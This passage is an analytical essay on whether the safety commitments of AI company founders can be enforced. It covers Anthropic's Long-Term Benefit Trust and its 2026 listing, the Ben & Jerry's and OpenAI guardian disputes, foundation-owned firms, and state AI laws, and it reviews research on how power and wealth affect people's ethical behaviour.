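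The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts like those at the Pugwash conferences helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept limits on nuclear tests and missile defences. This is probably the best case for Pugwash's influence. The world's stockpile still grew from roughly 6,000 warheads in 1957 to about 70,000 in 1986, though nobody knows how many there would have been without the conferences.

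Very little of Rotblat's influence came from his resignation. He could not explain it to his colleagues at the time, and the public did not learn the story until his 1985 essay, Wellerstein notes. At Pugwash he worked with other veterans of the Manhattan Project, some of whom had stayed to the end. He stood out for his 50 years of persistent work, which a scientist who had remained at Los Alamos until August 1945 could also have done. Rotblat did not think that leaving had made him immune to wartime pressure. He wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation, because people seem to abandon their morals once a war begins.

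Coxon, unlike Rotblat, could speak immediately, and politicians responded within days. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), though paddo notes Sanders was already drafting one. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". The speaker of New York City's council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October about proposed local safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do.

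The first Pugwash conference took place more than twelve years after Rotblat left Los Alamos. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If they are right, someone who leaves an AI laboratory now has a little over three years to accomplish more from outside than she could have by staying.

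## The view that commitments last only if outsiders can enforce them

James Franck joined the atomic bomb project on the condition that he could put his views to senior officials. The condition did not oblige them to follow his advice, so they gave up almost nothing by granting it.

Some people conclude from cases like this that a promise lasts only if somebody else can enforce it. Good intentions fade, and a person who keeps hers may lose a vote or her job. On this view it matters little whether power corrupts founders or competition leaves them no choice, because an outsider who can block a decision can block it either way. A laboratory can delete a web page promising that independent testers will examine every model before release, but if it signs a contract that costs it $2 billion for each untested release, the commitment has a good chance of outlasting a new chief executive or a bad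 year.

Enforcement also preserves promises that no longer make sense. For example, a strict contract would penalise a laboratory for replacing a long, outdated test with a shorter and better one. One way around this is to give the power of enforcement to people who can use their judgement, such as a mission guardian, a person or body that can put a company's purpose above its investors' interests. How well this works depends largely on who appoints the guardians, who can dismiss them and what they can stop in practice.

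### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic pointed out in 2023, when it described its governance plans, that only the stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of an ordinary company. The directors therefore have good reason to put the stockholders' financial interests first, even where the law lets them consider other people's interests.

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law does not fix how much weight each should get. A board would probably be acting lawfully whether it gave up $5 billion in sales to delay a risky model or weighed the same facts and released it. The statute protects either decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest,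 unless nobody of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it.

The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. Only stockholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so anyone with about 22,500 of them could qualify. Most pension funds could therefore bring a case, though they would struggle to win. Members of the public could not sue to enforce the balance, although the company exists partly for their benefit, and someone injured by a model would have to rely on other laws.

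In practice, this legal form mainly protects directors who already want to put safety first, because it gives them an answer to investors who object. It does little to restrain directors who prioritise profit. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, writing that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. It set up a body of guardians to address this.

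### The ice cream company

Before OpenAI and Anthropic, Ben & Jerry's was the only company to have given guardians this kind of power over investors, according to the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and ran it as a business with progressive politics. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the two sides agreed that Ben & Jerry's would keep its own board, controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. The board could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission" and "brand integrity", while Unilever kept control of operations and finance.

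For about twenty years, Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. Then, in July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, because they considered the sales inconsistent with the social mission. In response, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and others boycotted Unilever and Ben & Jerry's. An activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever ended up in court. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute and that the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

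The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022, before the old licence ran out, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. If the directors had done nothing, the licence would still have needed Ben & Jerry's consent at its next renewal. Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025, so the directors can no longer impose costs on Unilever.

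Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians harmed the investors and also achieved the opposite of their mission. They place OpenAI's board in the same category, because it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days. Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, since founders, investors and employees with shares all press them to give way. Fried and Reiter accept that danger but think guardians can also do too much. A company can pay its directors in shares if it wants them to raise profits, but nobody knows how to design a bonus for benefiting humanity. If investors also cannot dismiss the guardians, little prevents a guardian who misjudges the situation from doing damage.

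Two failures are a small sample, and Fried and Reiter do not claim that such guardians always fail. Unilever's losses may have had other causes, such as its unpopular £50 billion bid for GSK's consumer health business, which became public in January 2022. The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes it discusses, a role that could have affected its conclusions.

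The Ben & Jerry's case also supports a different conclusion, that guardians with formal power may still depend on other people to make it effective, as Pfeffer and Salancik would have predicted. The directors had the right to make a decision about the brand, but Unilever controlled the contracts and assets that could undo it. If the directors could have blocked the deal with the Israeli licensee, they might have achieved their aim, though at the same or greater cost to Unilever. OpenAI's board likewise had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not run the company without the employees who threatened to leave.

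### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic included a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the documents for its first big funding round in 2021, then spent two years revising the design. The result, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Delaware law treats it as a purpose trust, which serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic responsibly balances its stockholders' interests with those of other people and its public benefit purpose.

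Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. One of them, Paul Christiano, was an AI alignment researcher. The others ran RAND, Evidence Action, the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Effective Ventures. The trustees now choose their successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals.

Of the original five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained when the company filed for its listing in October 2026. The other three trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks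 the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its members have run large institutions and advised governments, which may help them stand up to a chief executive, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

The Trust's main power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove directors. At first it could choose one of Anthropic's five directors, and that number was due to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The board later grew to seven directors, and since February 2026 the Trust has had the right to elect four of them. It chose Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company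 Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors.

The Trust's fourth board seat became vacant when the director Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and it was still vacant in late October. During those months, the Trust had the right to choose a majority of the board but had chosen only three of its six members. The other three were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) noted that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force before the listing.

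The trustees also receive advance notice of certain decisions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. This gives them time to talk to their directors or replace them, but they cannot veto the decision themselves. The company has said it does not expect them to intervene in ordinary business. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus explicitly denies them any authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

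Anthropic's Trust is better suited to changing the company's direction over a year than to stopping a particular launch. If the trustees heard on a Friday that Anthropic would release a dangerous model on Monday, they could call the directors they had elected. If those directors agreed with them and had enough votes, the board could tell the chief executive to wait. If the directors disagreed, the trustees would have to replace them, and the model would be on sale by then. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier had seen no explicit rule that management must leave such a release to the board. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, by contrast, gave a committee of its non-profit explicit authority to halt a release.

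Frazier also called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The arrangement is supposed to make the company's conduct depend less on its founders' character, but it relies partly on the character of people the founders helped to select. However, the trustees own no shares in Anthropic and did not build it, so they have less reason than the founders to persuade themselves that a release is safe.

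### What the founders gained at the listing

The November 2026 listing created another special share, Class F, which a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) excludes the election of the Trust's directors from this power. The founders can therefore choose three of the seven directors, and the Trust chooses the other four.

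Dario Amodei owns only about 2 per cent of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so without the founders' supervoting shares he would have little influence as a stockholder. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their extra votes follow those of the ordinary stockholders. The founders lose these extra votes once fewer than three of them have been at the company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which would slow a hostile takeover.

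The founders also have some influence over one of the Trust's own four seats. When the Trust fills this designated seat, or removes its director without alleging misconduct, a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of the employees. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, describes this rule. If the employees sided with the founders, the Trust would be sure of choosing only three of the seven directors, the same number as the founders, and the designated director could break a tie between the two sides. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

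However, the employees may not always side with the founders. Many joined because of the company's mission and might defend a trustee's choice against a chief executive who seemed to have abandoned that mission. But most also own shares, so they would have a financial reason to vote against a director known for delaying products.

Ordinary investors gained almost no power. Anthropic warned buyers of its public shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, but their stock is non-voting. The suppliers that Anthropic depends on therefore have to rely on their contracts, which govern when it can draw financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that anyone has used them to apply pressure.

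### Who can dismiss the guardians

Anthropic announced the Trust as an experiment that might need correcting, so it included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic did not publish the percentages, and the full details were still not public when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026. loops found no such override in the September version of the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

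Fried and Reiter call this mechanism a "kill switch" and think it makes Anthropic much less likely to repeat what happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Guardians who know that investors can dismiss them will hesitate before doing anything reckless, and investors can remove them if they do it anyway. They expect any company that installs guardians in future to copy the mechanism. They accept that it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

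Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the governance of AI companies, complained mainly that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked (*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, 2024). The Trust is most valuable when safety is very expensive, which is also when investors have the most reason to override it. Few stockholders would bother to organise against the Trust's directors for delaying a model by two weeks, but a two-year delay that cost investors several hundred billion dollars could quickly produce the supermajority needed for an override.

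Both sides may be right about the mechanism, because they worry about different mistakes. Fried and Reiter worry that a guardian's misjudgement will harm investors and the mission, and they are right that if a laboratory is destroyed, its safety researchers may go to competitors. Stein-Perlman worries about a guardian who judges correctly and loses. Which mistake matters more depends on how dangerous the technology is. A board that can wreck its parent company seems the bigger problem when the product is ice cream, but if a technology might cause a catastrophe, a guardian who sometimes delays a safe model could still be worth having.

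Trustees may still be useful even if investors can dismiss them. It would be hard to dismiss the trustees of a listed company quietly, and employees, customers and regulators would want to know why it had happened. The Trust could then alert outsiders to a problem even where it failed to restrain the company. This depends on people knowing the rules well enough to recognise when somebody has broken or changed them, which is a good reason for Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, as loops asked it to do.

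The listing may also have changed who controls the failsafe. If its votes are counted as in a general stockholder vote, outsiders hold at most 49.9 per cent and can never form a supermajority without the founders. If the threshold were 75 per cent, to take a hypothetical figure, the founders would need about half of the outsiders' votes as well as their own. The founders could then remove guardians they disliked whenever enough investors agreed, but investors could no longer use the failsafe on their own to protect themselves from reckless guardians, which is the purpose Fried and Reiter describe. If each class of stock is counted separately instead, investors might keep more of their old power.

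Under the trust agreement, the company can go to court to make the trustees follow the Trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Such arrangements are apparently normal in Delaware, but they leave enforcement to the people whose interests the trustees may need to override, and the public has no part in it.

### Companies that belong to foundations

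The claim that only three companies have had guardians of this kind depends on a narrow definition. Foundations control many large companies, especially in Denmark and Germany. Fried and Reiter exclude Bosch and Patagonia because those companies have no outside investors for the guardians to override. They also exclude the chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk because the missions of their controlling bodies fit well with making money.

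The German optics company Carl Zeiss comes closer to a counterexample. Its co-owner, the physicist Ernst Abbe, created the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889 and gave it his shares two years later. The foundation's statutes of 1896 gave workers paid holidays, pensions and a share of the profits, and limited senior managers' pay to a multiple of the average worker's. These commitments cost money and bound managers who had never known Abbe. The foundation still owns the parent company and may not sell it. Yet the company used thousands of forced labourers during the Second World War. Abbe's rules had been in force for more than forty years by then, but they did not protect people whom a dictatorship had ordered to work there.

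Fried and Reiter's exclusion also covers Zeiss, whose parent company has no outside stockholders. Novo Nordisk does have outside stockholders, but its foundation controls about three quarters of the votes with a little over a quarter of the shares. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground to the American firm Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, the foundation wanted a faster and deeper change of board than the directors did. The chair and six other independent directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's own chairman took over as chair. Other investors owned most of the company but could not have stopped this, which shows that a guardian can dominate a large listed company. However, the foundation was trying to make the business more competitive, so the case also supports Fried and Reiter's point that such a guardian seldom has to choose between its mission and profit.

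Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned companies since the 1990s. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies under different kinds of owner. Foundations kept their companies longer than other owners did, and those companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and were more likely to survive. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared listed Danish companies and found that those owned by foundations performed at least as well as the others.

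These findings count against any general claim that companies go wrong when investors cannot dismiss the people in charge, but they are weaker evidence about AI laboratories. Founders usually give foundations businesses that are already profitable, which may partly explain why those businesses survive so long. Low borrowing and patient growth also suit a brewery or an instrument maker better than a laboratory that has to find $70 billion to pay its suppliers within a year. And a government authority supervises Danish foundations and can remove board members who fail in their duties, while Anthropic's trustees have no comparable supervisor.

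### Guardians and the law

A law has two advantages over a private guardian: a company cannot dismiss the state attorney general, and its competitors must obey the same rules. Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much for society, since other companies will take up profitable work that the guarded ones refuse. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks as well as incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on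 Frontier AI* (2026). These laws mostly hold companies to frameworks they write themselves, so a company can still lower its standards by publishing a weaker one. The penalties are also small. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so the publicity from a violation would probably hurt it more than the fine. Anthropic's trustees could in principle demand much more than any of these laws, including an indefinite delay to a model that met every published rule, but only if they were willing and could keep their positions afterwards.

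## Evidence on whether power and wealth make people less moral

How closely outsiders need to watch the head of a laboratory depends partly on how power affects her morals. Psychologists have studied the effects of power for decades, mostly on students, and economists have studied how politicians' finances change after they win office. Both have had to deal with a problem Acton left unresolved: power may corrupt people, but corrupt people may also be better at getting power.

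### How researchers study power

The easiest way to study the effect of power is to ask some participants to write about a time when they had power over somebody, and the rest to write about something else, such as an ordinary day. Everyone then does a task in which they can behave well or badly. In *From power to action*, Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) found that people who felt powerful were more likely to do something about an annoying electric fan. They were also more likely to act in a game that set their own interests against the group's, whether the action helped the others or harmed them.

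Researchers assign the essays at random, so any reliable difference in behaviour must come from the essay. But remembering power is not the same as having it, and participants may guess what the researcher expects. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) raises the second problem about experiments that call one participant a manager and another a subordinate, because the labels hint at how each should behave.

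Some researchers avoid this by giving participants real control over other people's money without mentioning power. They still assign control at random, and a selfish choice costs someone real money. But the power lasts only about an hour, and the sums are small.

Studies of real officeholders cover people who have held power for years and handled large sums, but those people were not chosen at random. If a company tended to promote dishonest employees, a survey would find more dishonesty among its managers than among their subordinates, even if power had changed nobody. If it tended to promote honest employees, the survey could miss a real corrupting effect. Economists therefore look for cases where luck largely decided who got power, such as very close elections.

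### What the pooled studies found

Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples from 95 articles on power, status and unethical behaviour. Power is control over things other people want, and status is respect from others. Unethical behaviour rose with power and fell with status. The link with status could run in either direction, since admired people have a reputation to lose and people caught cheating lose admiration. Founders of AI laboratories usually have a lot of both power and status, so the two effects might partly cancel out.

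Research has not settled how the effects of power and status on helping differ. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) examined helpful acts that would not raise the helper's own status, and found that power promoted them more than status did.

Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University led a much larger synthesis, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), which covers 1,712 results from 813 samples and 269,534 participants. Power was associated with more attention to rewards, more positive emotion and less restrained behaviour. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business), Sabey compares power to caffeine because it "enhances or ignites what would normally be there". Powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also more likely to take risks, act aggressively and sexually harass people.

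This theory could be right even if power did not make people less moral on average, because less restrained behaviour can be kind or cruel. Testing the comparison with caffeine, or Caro's view that power reveals character, requires evidence of what people were like before they had power.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from experiments that gave people a temporary sense of power and then measured how helpful they were. The effect sizes below are differences between two groups, measured in standard deviations; researchers usually call 0.2 small. The average effect was close to zero, at −0.08 for behaviour experimenters observed. The effect was similar whether participants remembered having power (−0.03) or held a powerful position during the experiment (−0.10).

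Zhu and colleagues found that the effect of power on helping depended on whether other people could see the helpful act. When they could, power increased helping by 0.75, a large effect. When nobody could, power reduced it by 0.37, though that result could be chance. If the pattern is real, it would matter for laboratories, because their pledges are public but almost nobody can see how many days a team spent on a safety test.

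But the figure of 0.75 rests on ten results, and four of them, including the three largest, appear to come from two experiments that Zhu and colleagues counted twice, once from an unpublished work and once from a published one. The numbers of participants and the proportions of women match exactly. The list of studies also contains impossible entries, such as an effect of −0.88 with a margin of error running from 0.62 to 1.14. These entries may only be slips in the table, but somebody should redo the calculation before anyone relies on the figure.

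### Leaders who divided real money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues described two experiments at a Swiss business school. For the first, they recruited 478 students and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader controlled the earnings of one or three followers, who were in the same room but did not know who their leader was.

A leader with one follower could accept a default split of 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points and cost the follower 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which paid them an extra 150 points and cost their followers 180 in total. Leaders who took more for themselves therefore always left the group poorer. Bendahan and colleagues treated extra followers and extra options as two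 forms of power, and estimated these chances that a leader would choose selfishly:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment is closer to the case of a founder who makes a promise and later has a reason to break it. Before it began, the researchers asked everybody what a responsible leader should do. About 81 per cent chose the default split, 16 per cent the generous one and 3 per cent the selfish one, and the researchers announced these results to the whole group. They then made 168 students leaders for three stages of five rounds each. Each leader started with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 leaders chosen at random received two more followers, and in the third they also received the very selfish fourth option. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout. Leaders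 earned $59 on average, and the most selfish earned up to $98.

Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose selfishly. In the last two stages, 53 per cent of those without extra power broke this standard at least once, compared with 81 per cent of those with extra power. If the extra power made nobody behave better, about a third of the powerful leaders who broke the standard did so because of it, and the rest would have broken it anyway.

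This is good evidence that giving people power makes them behave worse, but it is less clear that power changed them. The probability that a powerful leader chose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage was 20 per cent at the start, 25 per cent after leaders gained the extra followers and 39 per cent after they gained the fourth option. The first increase was small enough to be due to chance. The second came when the reward for selfishness rose from 50 points to 150. A student who had always been willing to act selfishly for 100 points, but not for 50, would have behaved well until then and badly afterwards without any change of character.

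The finding about extra followers in the first experiment has a similar weakness. The selfish option made followers lose 60 points in total whether there was one follower or three, so each of three followers lost only 20. Some leaders may have thought a small loss to each of several people was less serious than a large loss to one.

Giurge and colleagues repeated the first design with 177 leaders and also tested how they reasoned about moral dilemmas. Leaders with more options again made more selfish choices. Leaders with more followers relied less on principles of justice and the common good when they considered the dilemmas. This result is harder to explain by temptation, because the dilemmas were unrelated to the game. Giurge and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that this poorer reasoning led to selfish choices.

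### Whether good character protects people

Bendahan's team had given the students a personality test several weeks before the second experiment. Those who scored high on honesty behaved better at the start, but extra power did not affect them measurably less than it affected the others. The effect of power was more than twice as large among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone.

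Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured moral identity, which is how important traits such as being caring, fair and generous are to a person's sense of self. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes their experiment with 102 undergraduates. Some wrote about a time when they felt powerful and others about an ordinary day. The researchers then told each student that they shared a pool of 500 points with other people and could take up to ten. Each point a student took improved their chance of winning $100, but nobody could win if the group's total went over a limit that the students did not know.

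Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5, while those with a strong one took about 5.5 and showed more awareness of how their choices would affect others. A survey of 173 working adults found a similar pattern. Assertive people were more likely than others to say that they had cheated their employer in the past week if their moral identity was weak, and less likely if it was strong.

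This is the best experimental support for Caro's view, because DeCelles and colleagues measured character separately from the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Grigorios Lamprinakos and colleagues found something similar in 2024, in work they summarised for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They asked online workers, who could win up to $4, to list good or bad things about cheating and then to remember having or lacking power. Remembering having power increased cheating among those who had listed good things and reduced it among those who had listed bad things.

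Both results depend on remembered power. If DeCelles divided her students evenly, only about 50 wrote each kind of essay, and power made a difference of one point in each group. Bendahan's leaders had actual power, earned much more and broke a standard they had just endorsed, so their behaviour probably deserves more weight. Still, 168 leaders may be too few to detect a modest protective effect of honesty. A strong moral identity may help, but nobody has shown that it is enough when the temptation is large.

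Culture may also matter. Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) ran four studies with 447 participants, some of them in Britain and China. Power was associated with more corruption among people with individualist values and less corruption among those with collectivist values. Zhu and colleagues found no such difference in helping behaviour, and the average effect was close to zero in both Eastern and Western samples.

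### Politicians, officials and mayors

Indian law requires candidates for state office to disclose what they own. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) used these disclosures to compare election winners with runners-up. The winners' assets grew 3 to 5 per cent a year faster. At 4 per cent a year, a winner would finish a five-year term about 22 per cent richer than an otherwise identical loser. The difference also appeared in close elections, where the two candidates should have been about equally greedy beforehand. It was larger for ministers and in more corrupt states, which suggests that winners made money from their offices.

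Chaudhary and Yuan (2021), in *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments*, followed senior Indian civil servants, whose salaries are fixed. After an official moved to an important ministry, the value of their assets grew 10 per cent a year faster. Comparing each official before and after the move removes most of the selection problem, though an official who had already decided to make money might have lobbied for the move.

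These studies show that holding office itself makes people richer, probably often by improper means. They cannot show that it changes anyone's values, because a politician who takes bribes in office may always have been willing to take them but previously had no influence to sell.

Brazilian mayors can serve two consecutive terms, so only first-term mayors can run for immediate re-election. First-term and second-term mayors have the same powers. From 2003 the federal government chose towns by lottery and audited their use of federal money. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, found that first-term mayors misused 27 per cent less federal money than second-term mayors, who each stole about $55,000 more.

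Second-term mayors may have been more corrupt because they had stopped worrying about voters, or because they had learned to be corrupt, which would be closer to Acton's idea. Ferraz and Finan compared them with first-term mayors who had as much political experience, and the gap in corruption remained. The gap was small in towns with local media or public prosecutors. Experience should have made mayors more corrupt there too, so learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although Ferraz and Finan could not rule it out. Their mathematical model assumes that each mayor is either honest or corrupt and never changes. Corrupt mayors in the model behave well in their first term because they want a second.

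Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025) later found a weaker effect using more evidence. For *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, they used an AI model to read all 2,197 audits from 2003 to 2015, about 185,000 pages. First-term mayors were 4.7 percentage points less likely than second-term mayors to have any corruption in their audit, but the differences in the number of cases and the share of money involved could have been due to chance. The effect was clear in the years Ferraz and Finan studied, almost absent from 2005 to 2012, and then strong again. Prosecutions of mayors were more common in the middle period and declined afterwards. Dahis and colleagues think that when the courts were a serious threat, mayors in both terms may have had a reason to avoid corruption, so the next election mattered less.

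### Whether dishonest people seek powerful jobs

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang tested directly whether dishonest people are more likely to want government jobs. They paid Indian university students according to self-reported dice rolls, so anyone could cheat without getting caught. Students who reported improbably high totals were more likely to want a government job. The same test predicted which government nurses would stay away from work without permission, so it seems relevant to behaviour outside the laboratory. Other measures of dishonesty in the study did not reliably predict who wanted a government job.

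In Denmark, which has very little corruption, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the opposite in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019). The more honest students preferred public service, while the dishonest ones preferred better-paid private jobs. People who want money seem to choose the jobs where they expect to make it. A laboratory's recruits may therefore be more honest when it is small and poor than after its shares have made its early employees rich, though neither study looked at technology companies.

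According to Dorf on Law's *Avoiding the Perils of Power* (2016), research by the psychologist Dacher Keltner, whose theory Sabey tested, suggests that groups tend to give power to considerate people, who then become more selfish. If Keltner is right, a founder's early kindness is real but a poor guide to how she will behave later. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* reports a German comparison that gives more weight to personality. It found that 76 people in prison for serious white-collar crimes were more narcissistic than 150 managers outside prison.

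### Whether the rich behave worse

Founders usually become rich as well as powerful, and wealth might also make people less moral. The psychologist Paul Piff and his colleagues made the best-known case that it does. *Having less, giving more* (2010) reported four studies in which lower-class people were more generous, charitable, trusting and helpful than upper-class people. *Higher Social Class Predicts Increased Unethical Behavior* (2012), also by Piff and colleagues, reported seven more studies. Drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians. In other studies, upper-class participants were more likely to lie in a negotiation and to cheat for a prize.

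Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, tested whether rich people would do a stranger a small favour when they did not know anyone was watching. They misdelivered 360 envelopes to homes in a Dutch city. Half went to rich households, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and half to poor ones, with about €27,000. Each envelope was thin enough to see through and held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, with either a banknote or a transfer card that only the grandson could use.

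The rich households sent back 81 per cent of the envelopes and the poor households 38 per cent. Need explains part of the difference, since poor households returned fewer of the envelopes with cash, and fewer as more weeks passed since payday. But they also returned only 48 per cent of the envelopes with transfer cards, which were useless to them, while rich households returned 86 per cent. Andreoni and colleagues found that postal workers in poor areas were not losing the letters.

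Returning an envelope takes about three minutes, so this is weak evidence about how the rich behave when honesty requires a large sacrifice. Leigh and Leigh (2018), in *The Misaddressed Letter Experiment*, also found higher return rates in richer neighbourhoods. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour*, a study of Australian suburbs, found that return rates rose with residents' education and type of work but had no consistent link with their economic resources. This suggests that wealth itself may not explain the higher return rates.

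Junhui Wu and colleagues published the largest synthesis in 2025. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), it combined 1,106 results from 471 studies with 2.34 million participants and found that people from higher social classes were slightly more helpful and generous. The Jerusalem Post reported that the link was stronger when others could see the generous act.

The claim that rich people are generally less moral therefore looks wrong, or at least much too simple. But nearly all this research compares rich people with poor people rather than following people as they become rich. It also provides little evidence about how someone behaves when they stand to gain another $100 million from one decision.

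### Retractions and failed replications

Several famous studies of power have not held up well. Smithsonian Magazine calls the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971 a vivid illustration of Acton's maxim, because students playing guards began to abuse students playing prisoners. Thibault Le Texier searched the experiment's archives and reported in 2019 that the organisers had told the guards how to treat the prisoners, so the guards may have been obeying instructions more than responding to power.

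In 2010, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap claimed that standing in an expansive "power pose" for two minutes raised testosterone and made people take more risks. A larger experiment in 2015 found neither effect, and Carney later said she no longer believed the effects were real.

Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who studied power among other subjects, invented data for many of his papers, and investigators found fraud in 55 of them. He co-authored Lammers (2010), a well-known paper on power and hypocrisy in which powerful participants condemned other people's cheating more than powerless participants did, but cheated more themselves. Lammers says the investigators cleared that paper. Another paper by Lammers and Stapel, from 2009, is closely related to Yudkowsky's advice about keeping rules. According to Giurge and colleagues, it found that powerful people relied on rules when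 a decision did not affect them, and on consequences when the decision would benefit them. Relying on that result would be unwise until a team without Stapel has replicated it.

No journal appears to have retracted the main papers by Galinsky, DeCelles or Bendahan. Giurge's experiment is a partial replication of Bendahan's, but nobody seems to have repeated DeCelles's experiment exactly. Piff's work has held up less well. Andreoni and colleagues report that two attempts to repeat one of the early studies of social class failed. The psychologist Gregory Francis argued in 2012 that the success of all seven studies in Piff's second paper was suspicious, since studies of that size should sometimes fail by chance even when the effect is real.

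### From students to founders

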